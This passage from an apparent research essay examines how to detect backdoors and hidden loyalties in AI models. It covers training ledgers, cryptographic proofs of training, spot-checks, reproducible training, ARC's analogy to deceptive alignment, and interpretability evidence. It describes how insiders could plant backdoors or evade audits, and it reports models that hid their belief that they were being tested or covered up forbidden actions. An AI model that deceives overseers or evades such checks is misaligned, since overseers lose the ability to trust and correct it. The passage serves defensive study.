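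If doctored conversations taught the model a loyalty, an exact rerun of the training would only reproduce it, so the investigator learns more by changing the run. Training again without the suspicious examples gives the clean comparison model that outside auditors lack. If any of 64 data sources could be responsible, the investigator can leave out half of them, see whether the behaviour persists, and keep halving the group that remains under suspicion. This takes six runs, provided that only one source is responsible and the behaviour is strong enough to measure. For a slight bias, the investigator would also have to repeat each run with different random seeds to learn how much untampered models vary by chance.

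An investigator can run a similar search on saved checkpoints without retraining. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten tests are enough to find the interval in which a behaviour first appeared, and the investigator can then read the data used in that interval. The search works only if the behaviour has a clear beginning and the investigator can provoke it. It wouldn't work for a signature backdoor, but that edit is visible in the weights.

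This evidence is useful only if the insider could not have rewritten it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that makes later changes detectable. It starts with a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of training documents and another of the starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds the documents used and a fingerprint of the new weights. Nobody can later substitute other weights or documents without changing the fingerprints. The ledger does not verify that training on those documents produced those weights.

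### Certifying the random numbers

A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed program on agreed data is a stronger tool than a ledger, and a customer can check it with little work. It would reveal edits to the finished weights, but not a key hidden in the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore list three ways to certify the random numbers too:

- The customer supplies the random numbers along with the data.
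- The trainer proves that it sampled the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers jointly, and at least one of the servers is honest.

To generate numbers jointly, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number of strings have a 1. If even one string is random, the result is random, because the other servers had to commit before they saw it.

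In practice the customer can supply a short seed and let a public generator do the rest. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a protocol of this kind, which issues a seed that the trainer couldn't have predicted, so a model prepared in advance fails the check. Choi and colleagues do without a second party and compute the seed $s$ from the training data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big).$$

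Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of one example produces an unrelated seed, so the trainer can't tailor the examples to starting weights or an order that it already knows.

The trainer can still try all 4.3 billion values of $r$ and keep the most convenient one, but this wouldn't be nearly enough to plant the cosine backdoor. In the implementation by Collins and colleagues, about 20 per cent of random vectors fitted a given key closely enough, and all 1,200 had to fit. The probability that an honest seed produces 1,200 fitting vectors is $0.2^{1200}$, or about $10^{-839}$.

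Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks to this approach. The trainer has to do considerably more work to produce the proof than to train the model. More seriously, the approach only helps a customer who knows exactly what training it wants but lacks the computers to run it. If the supplier uses its own expertise to design the training, a proof that it followed its own design is much less reassuring. An employee who selects the fine-tuning data is in a similar position to that supplier. The proof would confirm that the developer trained on the doctored conversations, and certified random numbers would make no difference, because the conversations work with any seed.

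### What proofs of training cost

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reviewed the time and memory needed for zero-knowledge proofs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. These proofs convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the private data or weights. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, and the program producing the proof has to work through them one layer at a time.

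Xia and colleagues' figures are for low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 2,000 such steps would take four to eight minutes to perform and three to six days to prove. A developer could accept that delay for an important model. At the same ratio, a month of pretraining would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

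Xia and colleagues also list a system that needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors, though its developers did not report the model's size. The system appears to be the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties the proof to the data's declared source.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. In their method, the developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adapt the model to the test. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This method would let an outside auditor measure a broad tilt in a model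 that the developer keeps secret. It wouldn't protect against a signature backdoor, because the backdoor doesn't affect the score on any text that the auditor can write.

### Checking a sample of steps

Repeating a few training steps takes much less computation than proving that every step was done correctly. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimiser's internal state at every step, and repeat a random 1 per cent of the steps. The fingerprint of the weights after one step must match the fingerprint before the next. The program computes this fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a few fixed vectors and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that an edit that leaves this fingerprint unchanged must alter more than a few weights. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most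 1.11 times as much memory.

The method detected nearly all insertions and substitutions of undeclared data large enough to poison a model, but the experiments spread the changes evenly over the run. A short burst is harder to catch. If a fraction $\varphi$ of steps is repeated and the insider tampers with $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^k.$$

The fixed-sentence backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison needed about 900 examples, which fill 28 training steps in batches of 32. Repeating 1 per cent of all steps would have a 25 per cent chance of catching them, and repeating 10 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance. The narrow loyalty they trained took 60,000 conversations, or 1,875 steps. If the insider hadn't declared those conversations, repeating 1 per cent of steps would almost certainly catch them.

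The guarantee also depends on who made the starting weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has them. If the verifier generated them itself, the trainer can't have hidden a key in them, but if the verifier accepted them from the trainer, the trainer could have. Their fast version runs an obfuscated fingerprinting program on the trainer's machine, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its results.

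Choi and colleagues offer a check that takes even less computation. It relies on a model temporarily performing better on examples it has just been trained on. A verifier compares each checkpoint's performance on the preceding examples with its performance on unseen ones. Using 1 per cent of the data, the check takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. It can show that the trainer skipped declared examples, but it can't find undeclared ones, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Choi and colleagues say their full protocol would miss a small amount of added data or a small edit to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

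*OVIG* (2026) adds a financial penalty to spot checks. The company that does the training puts down a deposit, and auditors repeat randomly chosen intervals of the training run. For a task that involved fine-tuning 25 million weights of a larger model, auditing 5 or 10 per cent of the 2,000-step intervals gave a practical balance between the cost of the audits and the size of the deposit.

### Repeating a run exactly

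Small edits can escape a check because repeated training runs usually differ slightly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Rounded to three significant digits at each step, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ gives 100, while $100+(0.4+0.4)$ gives 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over many steps. An investigator who has to tolerate these discrepancies can't rule out a deliberate change of the same size.

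In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, even on a different make of processor. They fixed the order of every sum, which slowed training somewhat. They also computed each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so it didn't depend on how the machines divided the work. The data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they ask many volunteers to check individual steps.

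This would expose every construction in the first row of the table above. It would also expose a tampered random layer if the volunteers also regenerate the starting weights from the seed. It would leave poisoned data in place but make it public.

Reproducing a model's scores is a much weaker check. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model with 7 billion weights from its published data and code, using different software and hardware. They judged the match by comparing the two models' results on held-out tests. A backdoored model would have passed the same comparison, because a backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged.

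Large developers already have reasons of their own to make training repeatable. *DASH* (2026) reports that training that gives identical results on every run is increasingly standard in the industry, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. Its scheduling makes one of the slowest parts of the computation up to 1.28 times as fast. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes software that keeps the training batches identical when the number of processors changes. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit by bit to find faults in production training of language models. An investigator could use the same tools to look for tampering.

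Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples, so an exact rerun has to reproduce every answer as well as every update. Choi and colleagues' method of computing the seed from the data doesn't work here, since the data don't exist when training starts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have still achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. Making a model's answers exactly repeatable at first reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and later work lowered that loss to about 34 per cent.

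## Whether ordinary training can obscure a disposition

A hidden disposition could also arise by accident, without an attacker, if training produced a model that behaves well only during training. In this scenario, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the model reasons about what its training rewards and acts accordingly until it finds clues that it has left the training environment. Could a disposition that nobody planted be as hard to find as a cryptographic backdoor?

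### Training in the attacker's role

Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied backdoors partly to learn about deceptive alignment. Their essay *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* maps one onto the other as follows.

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored model | Model that behaves well only in training |
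| Trigger | Clue that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

The last row is a worst-case assumption. Gradient descent has no intent to deceive, but a defence that works against every possible attacker would also handle whatever training produces. However, an unrestricted attacker can always get past any defence, and a restriction that makes defence possible may not hold for real training.

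The analogy suggests one reason for optimism. In ARC's game about recognising triggers, a defender with unlimited computing time can win if the bad behaviour occurs on much less than roughly one input in N, where N is the model's number of weights. The essay argues that a deceptive disposition would have to cause bad behaviour that rarely during training. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights trains on 7 billion examples and misbehaves on one in a million. It would misbehave 7,000 times, and training would discourage the behaviour each time.

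### Where the analogy fails

Christiano and colleagues at ARC doubt that this result applies to deceptive models. The winning defence relies on replacement models whose training data probably doesn't include a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. The replacements also come from a learning process similar to the one that produced the deception, so they might be deceptive too. The researchers suspect that the defence works only because their analogy between backdoors and deception is flawed.

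Other methods that replace a strange model with a more normal one have a similar problem. Planning toward a goal is a very general strategy, so a method that favors general solutions might favor the deceptive model.

The other big difference is that nobody holds a key in ordinary training. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker has a key that the defender can't compute. Everything that shapes an ordinarily trained model comes from the data, the program, the starting weights and the random numbers, and the developer can record all of them.

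ARC's researchers see this as an advantage for the defender. Their proof that general circuits have no efficient defence relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. A training record might help in the same way. In a talk on the analogy, Hilton recommends examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the bad behaviour appears.

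A training record is a poor substitute for a key, however, because it contains no right answer for a situation that never came up in training, while the key gives the defender the right answer for the suspicious input. The essay proposes new versions of the game that might fit training better. In one, the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can watch its own training run. In another, the attacker can choose the trigger, provided that it meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

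### Obfuscation without an obfuscator

The same proof hides a "punctured" key, which lacks the value at one input, inside an obfuscated program. According to the essay, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but it is much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Its good behaviour might have a gap in some rare situation, and people might be unable to tell from the weights how it reaches its answers. In 2024, people were already unable to tell this for most trained networks, despite years of interpretability research.

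Informal obfuscation defeats only the people and tools that have tried so far, whereas formal obfuscation defeats every efficient test. A page written in a simple substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, looks like nonsense to a reader, but a program that counts letters and common pairs can decode it in seconds. Similarly, a network could be opaque to every current method but easy to interpret with one that nobody has invented yet.

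There are also reasons to expect that other algorithms can find the structure that training finds. Training is an efficient algorithm, so Kaneko's limit on what can be learned from labels applies to it, and efficiently learnable classes have efficient defences. Gradient descent has difficulty learning parities, which are far simpler than the functions cryptographers use to hide things.

This makes accidental cryptography look improbable, but it doesn't guarantee that auditors will succeed. Nobody has proved that networks trained as language models form an efficiently learnable class. An auditor could also learn to imitate a model's usual answers without finding the rare situation in which it departs from them. And a model that already had a hidden goal might still choose to act on it only under a condition that is hard to fake, such as the factoring one.

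### How readable individual neurons are

The evidence on readability has changed a great deal since 2024. Much of it concerns neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers. Each neuron in a language model computes a number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's internal state.

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, training itself would obscure what the network had learned, and researchers would have to separate the concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders before they could interpret anything.

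In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix different jobs have gradually expanded from one job into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

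These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Other work supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those that use sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

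Goodfire's most detailed test covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations at each step, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

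So the neurons were less scrambled than they looked. The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different models and measures, but the increase is a good example of a problem that seemed hard largely because the tools were poor.

### From neurons to dispositions

A model with readable neurons can still be hard to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, or 37.9 per cent of its neurons, while the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5 per cent. A 500-token answer from the largest model therefore involves about 143 million activations. No person could read them all, so an auditor would have to know where to look or use a machine to read them.

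A second problem is that descriptions of neurons are based mostly on what the neurons usually do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in new situations. Suppose a neuron has a second function that appears once in a trillion tokens. A collection of 10 billion tokens has about a 1 per cent chance of containing an example, and a description that omits this function will still score well on ordinary text. Goodfire's agents can also write their own text, and they used it to make neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of that size did. But they would need some reason to try the situation in which the second function appears.

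Explanations can also look convincing when they are wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, several popular AI interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An explanation of a suspected disposition therefore has to do better than those the same method produces for a network without that disposition.

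The most relevant experiments look for hidden behaviour directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. This is close to what ARC's researchers feared, but studying the neurons also helped to show how the concealment worked, so it was not obfuscated in any strong sense.

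Researchers can also translate a model's activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A deceptively aligned model would need a belief of this kind to decide when to behave well. In 2024, Christiano's team hoped for defences that could spot how a model concludes that it is in training, but had few examples of defences that examine a model's mechanisms at all. The Claude result suggests that auditors can at least sometimes read such a conclusion in a model's activations, but it doesn't show how often they miss it.

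### Why Anthropic's team changed direction

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. Anthropic needs interpretability now, to catch misbehaviour in training and in use and to predict how training will affect a model. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing it down than earlier Claude models.

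The team has also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

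These decisions are evidence that full explanations take a lot of work with present methods, but only weak evidence that trained networks are obfuscated. Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and would apply even if a complete explanation were ten years of routine work away. An auditor may not need a complete explanation anyway, because explaining the part of the model that produces a hidden loyalty would be enough to find it.

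### Whether a striking property has a short explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) asks whether explanations must exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for a reason and expect to find one.

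ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. The striking property $P$ is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and a randomly behaving circuit gives each one a suitable output with probability about $2^{-n}$. The chance that it never happens is therefore roughly

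$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, about 1,024 inputs should violate the property, and the chance that none does is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and anyone who looks at its gates can see why.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some such reason. More exactly, it conjectures that an efficient algorithm exists that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, and that some advice makes it accept each circuit with property $P$, while no advice makes it accept for 99 per cent of random circuits. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt and which would give every unsolvable logic puzzle a short proof that it has no solution. The post *amplifying the computational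 no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of ARC's conjecture implies much stronger forms.

ARC finds it striking that a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does. It hopes to explain this completely and use the explanation to recognise unusual behaviour or estimate rare risks. ARC would welcome readable neurons, but its plan doesn't require them or a readable explanation, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that people will be able to read the important structures.

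Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor still has to find the explanation. The cosine backdoor of 2022 has a short explanation, the key, but no efficient algorithm can find the key if lattice problems are hard. Later plans from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) may offer a way around this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out ARC's hope of building tools that describe a model's algorithms during training and flag deceptive alignment as it appears. If the explanation were built up alongside the model, the auditor might not have to search the finished weights for it. ARC doesn't yet have everything it needs to build these tools.

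### What would count against each view

ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction, unless the refutation only exploited a mistake in the wording. Hilton adds that ARC would have to give up the conjecture if random circuits often had the property, because the property would then not be a coincidence worth explaining. Some coincidences also need no explanation because they are expected by chance. For example, among the 1,024 possibilities that 10 bits can specify, about ten should show a one-in-a-hundred event.

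Tigges and colleagues name three results that would have been evidence against reading neurons. Neurons might rarely have had identifiable roles, they might have responded strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might have been too poor to predict when they fire. None of these occurred in the model they studied. But these results concern what a neuron typically does, so a disposition could still be missing from descriptions that pass all three tests. A better test would use models with a rare disposition that nobody had deliberately planted. If auditors with accurate descriptions of the neurons kept missing it, readable neurons would be much less reassuring. inneratom-ai has announced a study to check the 90 per cent figure.

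Those who worry about informal obfuscation should become less worried if auditors regularly found such dispositions from the weights before anyone had seen the behaviour. Evidence that would support the worry is harder to get, because however many detection methods fail, a single efficient one found later would show that the problem was not hard. To establish hardness, someone would have to prove that any method for detecting a disposition in an ordinarily trained network could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The conjecture by Eggen's team about backdoors along learned directions is a step towards such a claim, but it is unproven and concerns a deliberately planted backdoor.
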